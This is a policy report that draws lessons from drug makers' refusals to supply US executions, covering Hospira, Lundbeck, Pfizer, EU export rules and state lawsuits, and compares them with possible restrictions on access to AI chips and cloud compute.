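# Drug Makers' Refusal to Supply Executions as a Precedent for Restricting Access to AI Computing Power

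## What execution drugs and AI computing power have in common

Lethal injection is the usual method of execution in the United States. Prisons have to buy the drugs for it, most of which are ordinary medicines that private companies make for patients. From 2011 the makers stopped selling them to prisons, under pressure from campaigners, investors and European governments. States then looked for other sellers and methods, and executions continued.

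Advanced AI also depends on specialised chips and data centres full of them, which developers mostly buy or rent from other companies. Drug makers and chip sellers are both upstream suppliers, meaning firms that provide an input another organisation needs before it can act. Either can refuse to supply a particular buyer or a particular use. If chip and cloud companies came under pressure to refuse an AI developer, the drug episode would be an obvious source of guidance. Nobody appears to have compared the two in print before, so the comparison here is this report's own.

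### What a lethal injection needs

Each state that executes by injection has a lethal injection protocol, a written procedure naming the drugs, doses and steps. For decades most states followed the same three-drug recipe, which Jay Chapman, then Oklahoma's chief medical examiner, invented in 1977 as a more humane alternative to the electric chair and the firing squad. Marris recounts in *Death-Row Drug Dilemma* that no panel of pharmacologists developed it. Sodium thiopental, an anaesthetic, first makes the prisoner unconscious, then pancuronium bromide paralyses the body and lungs, and finally potassium chloride stops the heart. If the anaesthetic fails, the paralytic can keep the prisoner from showing pain, a criticism repeated in ABC News' *The drug used in Tennessee's failed execution has come under past scrutiny* (2026). The recipe needed all three drugs, so losing the supply of any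 one disrupted it. In January 2011 the only American manufacturer of sodium thiopental stopped making the drug.

Many states, and later the federal government, switched to a single drug, pentobarbital. Doctors use this barbiturate to treat prolonged seizures and short-term insomnia and to sedate patients before anaesthesia, and vets use it to put animals down. The Justice Department's *Review of the Federal Execution Protocol Addendum and Manner of Execution Regulations* (2025) gives the standard injected medical dose as 150 to 200 milligrams and the lethal dose as somewhere between 2 and 10 grams. The federal and Tennessee protocols call for 5 grams, or 25 to 33 times the medical dose. Even so, Christa Pike was still alive after Tennessee gave her two doses in September 2026. The federal government dropped its pentobarbital protocol in January 2025, citing uncertainty about whether the drug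 causes needless suffering, and restored it in April 2026.

States use different execution drugs. The Death Penalty Information Center, a non-profit research group, lists Texas, Georgia, Missouri and Tennessee in its *State-by-State Execution Protocols* as using only pentobarbital. Alabama's three-drug injection starts with the sedative midazolam and Florida's with the anaesthetic etomidate. Oklahoma's protocol permits pentobarbital, sodium thiopental or a three-drug mixture, so officials have alternatives when one drug runs short.

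One firm may make a hospital drug's active ingredient and another the finished vial. The drug maker usually sells to a wholesaler, or sometimes directly to a pharmacy, and a pharmacist dispenses the drug on a doctor's prescription. Execution drugs have often skipped these last steps. An Oklahoma prison spokesman told Marris that the state got its pentobarbital from an unnamed private pharmacist, with "no prescription or anything". According to the Death Penalty Information Center, two companies, Hikma and Sagent, now manufacture pentobarbital in the United States, and both have written to states to object to its use in executions. Some prisons instead get drugs from compounding pharmacies, which mix them to order outside the approval process for manufactured medicines.

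The buyers of execution drugs are state corrections departments and the federal Bureau of Prisons, and they need very little. Texas obtained 20 one-gram vials in September 2024 and eight 2.5-gram vials in February 2025, a total of 40 grams, which is enough for eight executions. An injection also takes medical equipment, and at least one company that makes it, Baxter International, has objected to its use in executions. A spokesperson told The Intercept (2023) that the firm's 2017 statement against such use covered equipment as well as drugs.

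### What frontier AI needs

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A developer trains such a model by adjusting its weights, a vast set of numbers, until it performs well on large amounts of data, and then runs it for users. Both stages use compute, the processing power that specialised chips provide. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) estimates that the compute used in training grew 55-million-fold between 2010 and 2023.

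A company such as Nvidia designs the chips used for AI, called accelerators, and hires a contract factory to make them, usually one run by the Taiwanese company TSMC. The factory etches the circuits, and a further step called advanced packaging joins them to fast memory. Few firms can do any of this. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reports that a single firm supplies about 86 percent of AI accelerators and that Taiwan produces 92 percent of the most advanced logic chips. TSMC does about 90 percent of the packaging. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest circuits.

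Finished chips go to companies that build them into servers, which they sell directly or through resellers to the owners of data centres. Cloud providers are owners that rent out their machines, and neoclouds are cloud providers that mainly rent out AI chips. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) explain in *Governing Through the Cloud* that training and running the most advanced models takes data centres with tens of thousands of AI chips, and that developers often rent because these data centres cost so much to build. Some developers run their own data centres or have close ties to a big provider. Heim and colleagues give the examples of OpenAI's ties to Microsoft and Anthropic's to Amazon and Google.

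Once a model exists, a model host may store it for download or run it for customers. Hosts matter most for open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone to download and run. These models are widely used. In July 2026, Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66 percent of activity on OpenRouter, a service that routes users' requests to many models, though Akimitsu warns that data from one platform doesn't cover the whole market.

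Akimitsu measures how concentrated each stage is with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage market share. A monopoly scores 10,000, and US competition authorities treat anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Cloud infrastructure, where the three largest firms hold 63 percent of the market, scores only 1,410. The fast memory, which three firms make, scores 4,174, packaging scores 8,100, and ASML's machines score 10,000.

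On the same index, pentobarbital, an execution drug, scores at least 5,000 with two manufacturers, however they split the market. In 2011, when the Danish-owned firm Lundbeck was the only American maker, the drug scored 10,000. The upper ends of the drug and chip supply chains score similarly, but the index overstates their likeness because it leaves out compounding pharmacies, which can make a few grams of pentobarbital if they have the active ingredient. No comparable workshop can make a modern AI chip, so a high score is stronger evidence of a supplier's control for chips than it was for drugs.

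### The two chains side by side

| Place in the chain | Execution drugs | AI computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Maker of the essential part | Maker of the active ingredient | Chip factory |
| Owner of the product | Drug maker | Chip designer |
| Go-between | Wholesaler or pharmacy | Reseller or cloud provider |
| Buyer | Prison | AI developer |
| Activity | Executing a prisoner | Training and running a frontier model |

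Some of these pairings are closer than others. A drug wholesaler has no control over a vial after handing it over, and a chip reseller is in much the same position. A cloud provider keeps the machines and can end a customer's access to them, so it has much more power than any drug wholesaler had. The model host has no real counterpart on the drug side, since it handles what the buyer has produced.

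Some companies in the AI chain also fill several roles at once. Google designs chips, rents them out and builds frontier models with them. Such a company can refuse to supply its rivals but can hardly refuse to supply itself. Nothing like this existed among drug makers and prisons, although the Justice Department's *Restoring and Strengthening the Federal Death Penalty* (2026) proposes a law that would let federal agencies make pentobarbital themselves.

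The two cases differ most in the bottom rows. A prison is part of a government, and governments can change the rules in their own favour. According to the Death Penalty Information Center, every state that has carried out an execution since 2010 has adopted a law or policy that keeps parts of the process secret. An AI developer is normally a private company, and the government may support it, oppose it, or do neither.

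When a corrections department orders pentobarbital in gram quantities, a supplier can guess what it is for. An order for ten thousand accelerators reveals much less about its purpose, because the same machines can train a frontier model or forecast the weather. A drug maker could roughly enforce its objection to one use of its product by refusing to sell to one class of buyer. A chip or cloud company would usually have to learn more about what its customer was doing.

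### Two meanings of "precedent"

For suppliers, the drug makers' refusal to supply executions is a precedent only in the ordinary sense of an earlier case that people learn from. It is not a legal precedent, which is a court ruling that later courts must follow unless they explain why it doesn't apply.

Before and during the shortages, the Supreme Court decided several lethal injection cases in which prisoners argued that a method of execution was cruel and unusual punishment under the Eighth Amendment. The Justice Department's 2025 review discusses these decisions and notes that the Court has never struck down a method of execution. The Court did not rule on whether a company may refuse to sell drugs to a prison or whether a state may force it to sell. Neither a cloud company that cut off an AI developer nor a government that wanted to force the company to continue could cite these cases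 as authority.

Other well-known refusals by technology companies also succeeded without settling whether the companies were entitled to refuse. An article in the National Law Review describes how Apple resisted a government demand in 2016 to alter the security of its own product, and notes that the legal question was never settled. The article also cites the 2018 protest by Google employees against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to analyse drone footage. Google later withdrew from the work.

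An example can influence people without having legal force. Gibson and Lain (2015) argue that international norms against the death penalty entered the United States through what they call the "moral marketplace" and spread from there into public debate. They thought these norms might eventually affect how courts read the Eighth Amendment. If they are right, a supplier's refusal can matter even when the buyer finds the goods elsewhere, though this effect is much harder to measure than a drop in supply.

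### A question that evidence can answer

Whether the drug makers' refusals "worked" depends on what one hoped they would do. It is more useful to ask under what conditions suppliers' refusals stop an activity, delay it, make it more expensive or change its form.

A refusal stops an activity only if it permanently leaves the buyer without a workable source or substitute. Delay is more common, but it is harder to attribute to the refusal. The federal government carried out no executions between 2003 and 2020. It announced in 2011 that it could no longer buy one of the three drugs it needed, and it had secured pentobarbital by 2019. But prisoners had been challenging the protocol in court since 2005, and earlier administrations had not made executions a priority, according to the Justice Department's 2026 report. The shortage can account for only some of the seventeen years. Berger finds that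 executions have stopped in numerous states despite the Supreme Court's deference, often because of problems with lethal injection, but those problems are not limited to supply. Delays in AI will also be hard to attribute. A training run may start late because a supplier refused or because the data centre is waiting for electricity. By Akimitsu's account, a new US power plant now typically waits about five years for a grid connection.

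Cost is easier to observe. According to Rahman (2026), in *Indiana executes murderer with drug linked to pharmacy facing state probe*, Indiana paid $275,000 for six vials of pentobarbital in October 2026 and executed Jeffrey Weisheit the following month. His lawyers said a hospital would have paid $9,000, about a thirtieth as much. Akimitsu's paper helps to explain why the state went ahead despite the markup. If an input makes up a share θ of the cost of a product, a one percent rise in its price raises the total cost by θ percent. Where θ is small, a buyer can absorb an enormous markup, and only the loss of the input itself will stop production. Execution drugs seem to fit this description, since expert witnesses alone usually cost the federal government $250,000 to $350,000 in a capital case. Compute probably doesn't fit it. Heim and colleagues write of single customers whose workloads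 cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars or more, and at that scale even a doubling of the price could change a developer's plans.

When states went from three drugs to one, they changed how they carried out executions. A campaigner who wanted executions to end may see that as a failure, while a company that only wanted its own product kept out of them may see it as a success. Similarly, an AI developer that could not get the best chips might train a smaller model, or train the same one more slowly on older hardware.

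The first conditions are that every capable supplier refuses, including those outside the regular market, and that no substitute exists. Stocks also matter. Execution drugs expire, so a prison has to keep buying them. Indiana let two doses that had cost it $600,000 expire unused. Chips work for years after the sale, but a developer that rents them has no stock. A supplier also needs a way to know where its product ends up. Hospira, the last American maker of sodium thiopental, did not have one, and it gave up the drug when Italy, where it planned to make it, demanded an assurance that none would go to executions.

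Finally, governments can help or obstruct efforts to restrict supply. In 2009 and 2010 the US Food and Drug Administration let several shipments of foreign thiopental through to state prisons. Britain, where some of it came from, banned its export in November 2010.

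## How drug makers came to refuse, and how they enforced it

Hospira objected to executions well before it stopped making sodium thiopental. Its earliest protest in the Death Penalty Information Center's *Statements from drug manufacturers and medical professionals* dates from March 2010, and its spokesman told Marris that the company regularly contacted every state to say it disapproved. States used the drug anyway. Companies like Hospira went from disapproving to refusing only under outside pressure, and they needed new ways of distributing drugs to enforce their refusals.

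### Hospira and the Italian authorities

Hospira came under pressure because of where it planned to make thiopental. The firm that made the drug's active ingredient stopped producing it in the summer of 2009, and Hospira planned to restart production at its plant in Liscate, near Milan. That would have given the Italian government, which opposed the death penalty, a say over an American execution drug.

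The Community of Sant'Egidio, a lay Catholic movement in Rome that campaigns against executions worldwide, held talks with Hospira's Italian subsidiary that led to meetings with the foreign minister and the health ministry. Reprieve, a British charity that defends prisoners facing execution, also lobbied the Italian government, according to The Intercept's *Pfizer's Death Penalty Ban Highlights the Black Market in Execution Drugs*. Italy then asked Hospira to control the drug's distribution all the way to the final user.

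On 21 January 2011, Hospira announced that it would leave the sodium thiopental market. The company explained, in a statement reproduced in Texas Death Penalty's *Hospira To Stop Manufacturing Sodium Thiopental* (2011), that it had talked to its wholesalers and concluded that it could not keep the drug from reaching prisons. It feared that the Italian authorities would hold it liable if any did, and it would not expose its employees to that risk. At the time, 34 of the 35 states that used lethal injection relied on the drug, according to Correctional News' *Hospira Scraps Lethal Injection Drug* (2011).

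Some campaigners had asked Hospira for less than an end to production. The secretary of Hands Off Cain, an Italian group, said it would have been enough for the company to require medical use in its sales contracts and keep Italian-made thiopental out of prisons. In Hands Off Cain's *Excellent Decision by Hospira to Cease Production of Sodium Thiopental* (2011), he said the decision "far exceeds our expectations". But hospitals lost the drug too. Thiopental brought in less than a quarter of one percent of Hospira's sales, so dropping it was the cheapest way to comply.

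### The London supplier and the British export ban

Prisons that ran short of thiopental had meanwhile found Dream Pharma, a wholesaler that worked from rented space at the back of a driving school in west London. Arizona, California and Georgia all obtained its thiopental. Georgia's records were still public then, and lawyers for Emmanuel Hammond, a condemned man, used them to trace the drug to London.

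Mark Prisk, Britain's business minister, later explained the November 2010 export ban to the EU's foreign policy chief in *Letter to Baroness Ashton*. He wrote that the government had first checked whether any British thiopental went to American patients and found that none did. It limited the ban to the United States because hospitals in several developing countries still relied on the drug. In April 2011, at Reprieve's request, it decided to add pancuronium bromide, potassium chloride and pentobarbital, after a consultation again found no medical trade that the controls would harm. Prisk also asked the EU to adopt similar controls, since a British seller could otherwise move the drugs to another member state and export them from there.

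The British government could easily stop thiopental shipments to the United States without hurting anyone else, because every shipment was for executions. The makers of most other execution drugs, however, had a large medical market there.

### Lundbeck changes its mind

Lundbeck learned from reporters in January 2011 that Oklahoma had almost certainly used its pentobarbital to execute prisoners. It wrote to the state to object, but a spokeswoman told Marris that legally "we can't control that". The directors in Denmark said they could not regulate the matter because the American part of the company was involved, according to the World Coalition Against the Death Penalty's *Pressure mounts on Lundbeck to halt supply of execution drugs*. Lundbeck also argued that its only real option was to withdraw the drug, which would have harmed patients with severe epilepsy. Campaigners instead wanted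 it to make distributors sign agreements not to sell to prisons, but the company dismissed that idea in about March (Stanners 2011, *Lundbeck U-turn in execution drug row*).

Lundbeck then came under pressure from several sides. Reprieve talked to the company by phone and in meetings in Copenhagen. In May the Danish pension fund Unipension sold all its Lundbeck shares, worth more than $8 million, and criticised the company's lack of openness. ATP, a much larger Danish fund, kept its shares and asked for an explanation. In June more than 60 doctors published an open letter in the medical journal *The Lancet*, saying they were "appalled at the inaction of Lundbeck". Georgia executed Roy Blankenship with pentobarbital the same month, over the company's objections.

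On 1 July 2011 Lundbeck adopted an agreement much like the one it had turned down in March. It stopped selling pentobarbital through ordinary wholesalers and supplied it only through a "drop-ship" programme run by a specialty pharmacy. The company reviewed every order before shipment and rejected those from prisons in states that were carrying out executions. According to the press release in Hands Off Cain's *Lundbeck overhauls pentobarbital distribution program to restrict misuse* (2011), each buyer had to sign a form promising to keep the drug for its own use and not to pass it on without Lundbeck's written permission. Drop-shipping already accounted for about 9 percent of drug makers' shipments, according to Pharmaceutical Processing World, typically costly cancer treatments or drugs in low demand.

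It is hard to say which of these pressures mattered most. Maya Foa of Reprieve told the pensions magazine IPE that investors were a "crucial factor", but she had a reason to play up their part, since in the same interview she warned other drug companies that their shareholders would not tolerate the trade either. Lundbeck's investor relations officer said that foreign shareholders had shown almost no interest, although the company did take account of the views of ATP and other pension funds. ATP's own portfolio manager declined to guess how much difference the fund had made. The safest conclusion is that Lundbeck came to accept a solution it had called unworkable within about four months of bad publicity, and at little cost, since the drug brought in less than one percent of its sales.

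Lundbeck sold its rights to pentobarbital to an American firm, Akorn, in December 2011. The distribution controls stayed in place under Akorn, so a refusal could continue after the company that started it had sold the drug.

### The European rule on barbiturates

That same month the EU made it harder for European companies to supply American executions. Amnesty International had asked for changes to the EU's regulation on torture goods in March 2010, and the European Parliament repeated the request that June, according to oblogdee's *EU Commission Export Control on Lethal Injection* (2011). The regulation already banned exports of goods with no practical use except execution or torture, such as gallows, guillotines and electric chairs. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 1352/2011* (2011) required exporters to get a permit from their national authorities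 before shipping short- and intermediate-acting barbiturates, including thiopental and pentobarbital. The Commission chose permits over a ban because these drugs were developed for anaesthesia and sedation.

One stated reason for the EU export rule was that exporters had objected to their "involuntary association" with executions. Another was to put every EU exporter under the same conditions, so that a company that refused would not lose business to a European rival that didn't. The rule was therefore as much a response to the first refusals as a cause of later ones. It also had less reach than people often suppose. Lundbeck made its pentobarbital in Kansas, according to Bioscience Technology's *Danes restrict use of death penalty drug* (2011), and an EU export rule does not cover sales from Kansas to Oklahoma.

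The version that replaced it in 2019 was more explicit about proof (European Union, 2019). An exporter without a statement of end use has to show who will use the goods and for what. If it can't, the authorities may treat the goods as possibly meant for executions. When a company applies for a global authorisation, which covers more than a single shipment, the authorities also look at its internal procedures for keeping to the rules, so a drug maker with good distribution controls has a better chance of a permit.

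### Reprieve, investors and Mylan

After Lundbeck, Reprieve made much the same case to one company after another. Reprieve's *Helping pharmaceutical companies stop their medicines being used to kill* appealed mostly to companies' self-interest. It argued that as more makers restricted their drugs, the few that did not would become the states' "go-to" suppliers and face bad publicity, lawsuits and wary investors. It also offered confidential advice and pointed to distribution systems that already worked. The argument grew stronger with each company that accepted it, because fewer sellers were left to share the blame.

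Some investors sold their shares, while others kept them and tried to persuade the company to change. In March 2013 the Danish doctors' pension fund sold about €6.4 million of Hospira shares after the company ignored its questions about potassium chloride, another execution drug. Later that year the Dutch civil servants' fund ABP, which had kept its shares, announced that Hospira would stop the drug from reaching prisons. Reprieve's *How investors can support affected pharmaceutical companies* (2016) credits the doctors' fund with convincing Hospira. ABP credited its own asset manager's talks with the company, and the doctors' fund's chief executive told IPE that the news was "surprising", which suggests that his fund had not expected its sale to influence Hospira. Both stakes were small, and Hospira may well have been responding to something else.

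The best documented of these campaigns concerned Mylan, an American maker of generic drugs. Alabama had named one of its products, the muscle relaxant rocuronium bromide, in a new three-drug protocol. According to Reprieve, Mylan was the only approved American producer of the drug that had not restricted it. In October 2014 the German fund DJE Kapital sold its shares in Mylan. *Mylan faces investor pressures over use of drugs in US executions* (Ward, 2014) reported that the company replied only that it distributed its products through legal channels. Mylan was then moving its tax home to the Netherlands, so campaigners could also pursue it there. In March 2015 a Dutch lawyer, Bart Stapert, complained to the office in The Hague that handles grievances under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies. Six months later Mylan said it did not approve of its drugs being used in executions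 and would change its contracts with distributors.

By early 2018, more than 30 manufacturers and distributors had adopted such controls, according to Foa's *Dealing with medicines misuse in execution by lethal injection*. Foa, by then Reprieve's director, attributed the decline in executions, from 98 in 1999 to 20 in 2016, "in no small part" to the industry. The dates support only a weaker claim, because most of the decline came before the great majority of these refusals. There were 43 executions by injection in 2012, little more than a year after Lundbeck's decision.

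### Pfizer

Pfizer inherited the problem when it bought Hospira in September 2015. Hospira already had a policy against sales to prisons, but the Associated Press reported that month that Arkansas had bought potassium chloride with a Hospira label for eight planned executions. The New York State Common Retirement Fund proposed that Pfizer's shareholders ask for a report on the "flaws" in the system and how the company would fix them.

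Pfizer opposed the proposal. It told the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US stock market regulator, that the distribution of its products was ordinary business and not a matter for a shareholder vote. It also argued that lethal injection had received only "sporadic attention" and was not a significant policy issue (letters filed with McNair, 2016, *Pfizer Inc*). The regulator's staff accepted the ordinary-business argument on 1 March 2016, so Pfizer was free to leave the proposal off the ballot.

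Ten weeks later, on 13 May, Pfizer announced that it was enforcing restrictions on seven drugs. This changed less than the announcement suggested, because Pfizer itself had never been known to supply executions and Hospira's earlier policy had covered the same seven drugs. Foa told The Intercept that Pfizer had wanted a solution from the moment it bought Hospira, and that the talks were much easier than those with Lundbeck because other firms had already worked out the method. But the announcement meant that all the federally approved makers of drugs that states might use had now put them off limits for executions, according to WHYY's *Pfizer says it's blocking use of drugs for lethal injections*. Texas, which by then got its drugs from a pharmacy it would not name, said it expected no effect.

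### Equipment and nitrogen

The refusals later spread from drugs to medical equipment. In 2023 B. Braun, Fresenius Kabi and Johnson & Johnson, which make products such as catheters, syringes and tubing, joined Baxter in objecting to the use of their equipment in executions. An anaesthetist interviewed for The Intercept's *Companies Already Ban the Use of Their Drugs for Lethal Injection* pointed out that pharmacies cannot make catheters to order, so a shortage of equipment might be harder to get round than a shortage of drugs.

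Equipment such as syringes and tubing is also harder to trace, because US regulators track it less closely than controlled drugs and prisons routinely buy it for their infirmaries. Oklahoma's corrections department bought B. Braun catheters from the wholesaler McKesson between July 2021 and July 2023, a period in which the state executed nine people. B. Braun said that, to the best of its knowledge, none of the catheters were used in an execution. The state cited its secrecy law and would not say whether any were.

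Alabama carried out the first execution with nitrogen gas in January 2024. Soon afterwards three big producers, Airgas, Matheson and Air Products, said they had taken steps to keep their cylinders from prisons that wanted them for executions, according to Death Penalty Focus' *Three major nitrogen gas manufacturers will not allow their products*. Refusal had become so routine for suppliers that Airgas, owned by the French company Air Liquide, had already taken this position in 2019, years before anyone used the method.

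### Why the companies refused

Nearly all the drug makers that refused objected on ethical grounds, saying they made their products to heal people. There is no reason to think this was insincere, and a company could object without taking a view on the death penalty. Zydus, an Indian-owned drug maker, said it was neutral on capital punishment but still objected to the use of its products in executions. Ethical objections do not explain the timing, though. Hospira and Lundbeck both stated theirs months before they did anything to restrict supply, so something else must have moved them to act.

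Lundbeck most likely changed its position to protect its reputation. Cook, in *Danish company stops supplying Nembutal for US executions*, attributed the change to "a great deal of bad publicity". Doctors, who were among the loudest critics, also prescribe drug companies' products. Foa has written that there is "no secret" about the commercial reasons for these decisions, citing litigation, divestment and the press.

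Drug makers also feared lawsuits. The family of Dennis McGuire, who gasped and convulsed during his execution in Ohio in 2014, sued Hospira as a supplier of the drugs, and Reprieve used the case to warn others. Court costs were probably a smaller worry for a large drug company than the legal risk Hospira had feared in Italy, which extended to its staff and factory.

The threat to export licences affected fewer firms but put much more money at risk. Fresenius Kabi, a German company, supplied most of the propofol in the United States, where hospitals used this anaesthetic up to 50 million times a year. If one state used propofol in an execution, the EU might put it under export control, and Fresenius could lose a huge market because of a few vials. The company restricted its distributors in 2012, before any state had done so. It gave up sales to prisons to protect the rest of its sales, whereas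 Hospira and Lundbeck had only a tiny product, or a tiny part of a product's market, to give up.

### How the controls work

A drug maker that wants to keep its product out of prisons starts by cutting the number of companies that handle it. In August 2012 Fresenius reduced its American propofol distributors to 14 and prohibited them from selling to corrections departments. Pfizer likewise sells its seven restricted drugs only to selected wholesalers, distributors and direct buyers.

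The maker then restricts resale. Lundbeck's form bound every buyer, and Pfizer's wholesalers must promise not to resell to prisons for executions. Pfizer also asks government buyers to certify that the drugs are for their own use in prescribed patient care and "not for any penal purposes", according to the policy quoted in Reprieve's *Exposing the myth of the "humane execution"*. A prison that signs this certificate makes its own promise about how it will use the drugs. This matters because a contract between a manufacturer and a wholesaler does not bind the prison, and a prison that says nothing about its plans has not obviously lied.

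Drug makers need to check that distributors keep their promises. Lundbeck approved orders one at a time, which is feasible for a drug with few users but would be slow for one that hospitals buy in bulk. Companies can instead review sales data afterwards, and the Dutch office recommended doing so every month or two when it reviewed Mylan's controls in 2017. It also advised companies to add drugs to their lists as states adopted new protocols, to write to officials in executing states, and to oppose state secrecy laws. Without checks, the contracts can be rather weak. B. Braun's distributors agree not to "knowingly" sell to anyone who will use the products in executions, so a distributor that doesn't ask how a buyer will use them may supply an execution without breaking the agreement.

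If a drug still reaches a prison, the maker can punish the distributor and ask the prison to return the drug. The Swiss company Naari asked Nebraska to return thiopental that it had made in India and that a middleman was supposed to have sent to Africa for medical use. If a prison refuses to return a drug, the maker's only recourse is to go to court.

### Missouri's propofol, 2013

Missouri planned to use propofol for executions in October and November 2013, which no state had done before. It had obtained the drug from two suppliers. In September 2012 Morris & Dickson, a Louisiana wholesaler on the Fresenius list, mistakenly sent the corrections department a carton of 20 vials. In June 2013 the state bought 400 millilitres of Hospira's propofol, for a little over $2,000, from a distributor that Hospira said it had never authorised. A records request by the American Civil Liberties Union revealed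 both transactions, according to KBIA's *Mo. To Return Some Of Potential Execution Drug Supply, But Questions Remain* (2013).

Fresenius punished Morris & Dickson by withholding propofol from November 2012 to mid-March 2013, according to Fierce Pharma's *Fresenius punished distributor for selling its drug for executions*. The wholesaler, which supplied more than 600 hospitals, sent a salesperson to the prison for a day to ask for the carton back. One of its executives wrote "Please - Please - Please HELP" in an email quoted by CHEManager (2013). The state kept the vials for about a year and agreed to return them only on 9 October 2013, the week it released the records. It kept the Hospira propofol, which Hospira also wanted back.

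Returning one carton did not solve the problem, because Fresenius warned that where the propofol in an execution had been made would not matter in Europe. Missouri could cut off German supplies to hospitals even by using an American vial. The German government's human rights commissioner wrote to Governor Jay Nixon that an execution with propofol would "almost certainly lead to strict export controls" and a severe shortage, according to Death Penalty News (2013). Missouri's anaesthetists had also spoken out. Estimates of the European share of the American supply ran from 85 to 90 percent, and doctors told *Nature* that propofol had many uses for which there was no substitute, in an article Scientific American republished as *Bid to Use Common Anesthetic for Executions Threatens U.S. Patients*.

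Nobody sued over the vials. On 7 October Nixon, who supported the death penalty, said the executions would go ahead unless the courts stepped in. Four days later he called off Allen Nicklasson's execution, scheduled for 23 October, and ordered the state's corrections department to find another method. On 22 October the Missouri Department of Corrections (2013) announced that it would switch to pentobarbital supplied by a compounding pharmacy. The state executed Joseph Paul Franklin with it on 20 November and Nicklasson three weeks later.

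The prospect of EU export restrictions was enough to make Missouri give up propofol at once, because the state's own hospitals needed the same product from the same supplier. The 2011 rule did not cover propofol, which is not a barbiturate, and the Commission was still reviewing whether to add it. Missouri stopped executions for only about a month, since pentobarbital was available and using it posed no such threat to patients.

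### McKesson against Arkansas, 2017

In April 2017 Arkansas wanted to execute several men in less than two weeks, before its midazolam expired. It also had ten vials of the paralysing drug vecuronium bromide, made by Pfizer's subsidiary Hospira and sold by the wholesaler McKesson. McKesson said the sale was a mistake, since its contract with the manufacturer barred sales for executions. McKesson (2017) also said that the state had bought the vials on the pretence that they were for a prison health facility, had promised to return them, and had kept them even after a full refund. FindLaw reported that a deputy director of the corrections department admitted deliberately avoiding a paper trail. The salesman, who had kept their text messages, testified that the deputy director never mentioned executions.

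McKesson asked the court to undo the sale and order the return of its property. The suit put business at risk, since McKesson's parent company earned about $7.8 million a year from the state. One judge barred the use of the drug. McKesson moved to drop the case when a federal court halted all the executions, and refiled it when an appeals court lifted that halt. A second judge, Alice Gray, blocked the drug again on 19 April after a five-hour hearing. State lawyers replied that her order amounted to a stay of execution, that she had no power to grant one, and that the state was immune from such suits.

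The Arkansas Supreme Court lifted the order the next day, three hours before the first execution was due, and gave no reasons (Lynch, *Justices clear stops on lethal drug*). It also rejected a petition from Fresenius and West-Ward, which believed that Arkansas had obtained their drugs too. The state then carried out four executions that month, its first in nearly twelve years. Gray allowed McKesson's lawsuit to continue, and the state appealed (UALR Public Radio, *Arkansas Appealing Judge's Ruling On Execution Drug Lawsuit*, 2017), but no court ever decided whether McKesson was entitled to its drugs. In April 2018 both sides asked the Supreme Court to dismiss the case because the remaining vecuronium had expired (Womack, *State of Arkansas v. McKesson Medical-Surgical, Inc*, 2018).

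### Alvogen against Nevada, 2018

A year later, a manufacturer had more success. Nevada planned to execute Scott Dozier, who had given up his appeals, on 11 July 2018 with a combination of three drugs that no state had tried. Alvogen, which made one of them, midazolam, sued the day before. It said that Nevada had bought the drug from Alvogen's distributor by "subterfuge", hiding its purpose and implying that the drug was for medical use.

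Less than nine hours before the scheduled execution, Judge Elizabeth Gonzalez barred the state from using the midazolam, according to PBS's *Nevada judge halts execution after objections from drug company* (2018). She accepted that its use would do "irreparable harm" to Alvogen's reputation, the Death Penalty Information Center reported. Her order covered only the drug, but the state had no other way to carry out the execution that day and postponed it. In September she issued a longer-lasting injunction, finding that officials had acted in "bad faith" because they knew when they ordered the drugs that the manufacturers of all three prohibited this use. Nevada never executed Dozier, who killed himself in prison in January 2019.

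The claims in the two states were similar, and the outcomes differed mainly because Arkansas got its trial judge's order lifted before the execution and Nevada did not. Alvogen's success did not give other companies a right they could count on. Fresenius sued Nebraska that summer over drugs it believed were its own, but a federal court refused to intervene, and Nebraska executed Carey Dean Moore in August.

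### The states' objection and the companies' answer

Officials saw this as an attempt to block a lawful punishment by cutting off the drugs it required. In 2015 Supreme Court Justice Samuel Alito spoke of "guerrilla warfare against the death penalty". Mississippi's attorney general, Jim Hood, complained of the "strong-arm tactics" of some activists, and Texas told a court that anonymity was the only protection its pharmacies had. On this view, voters and legislatures had chosen to keep the death penalty and courts had upheld it, but a charity in London and a few pension funds were overruling them through the drug companies.

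This is largely fair as a description of the campaigners' aims. Clare Algar, then Reprieve's executive director, wrote in The New Republic's *Big Pharma May Help End the Death Penalty* that drug shortages were saving clients whom good legal arguments could not save, and that states usually pause executions before abolishing them. The evidence of intimidation is thinner. The Texas pharmacy whose name became public complained of hate mail, but reporters who looked into the state's official warning of violence found little to support it beyond a strongly worded letter and a blog post.

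The companies told states only to stop using their products in executions, not to stop executing people. They said their contracts prohibited this use, and that officials knew about the contracts and evaded them. Fortune's *These Two Drug Companies Want to Legally Block Executions in Arkansas* describes a brief in which Fresenius and West-Ward also argued that executions put public health and the companies' reputations at risk. In a later petition, they accused states of hoarding medicines that patients needed. The companies had a good case on the contracts, at least in Nevada, where a judge agreed that the state had acted in bad faith.

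Their answer is less convincing when every maker gives it. A state that loses one product can buy another, but after May 2016 no approved manufacturer was still willing to supply drugs for an execution. Each company had decided only about its own drugs, but together their decisions created a policy that no legislature had adopted. Advanced chips have far fewer suppliers than sedatives, so only two or three such decisions would have the same effect on an AI developer.

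## How states went on executing without the manufacturers

After May 2016 no approved manufacturer would knowingly supply drugs for an execution, yet states executed 23 people in 2017 and 47 in 2025. They used other drugs and sellers and, in a few cases, other methods. The replacements often cost far more than the original drugs, and several executions went badly wrong.

### Substitute drugs

States that could not buy thiopental turned to pentobarbital, and when Lundbeck's controls made that scarce too, some tried midazolam, a sedative in the same family as Valium. Florida was the first to use it, in October 2013. Prisons could find midazolam more easily than a barbiturate because several companies make it and hospitals use it heavily. But it does not relieve pain, and critics doubted that it would keep a prisoner unconscious through the two painful drugs that follow it.

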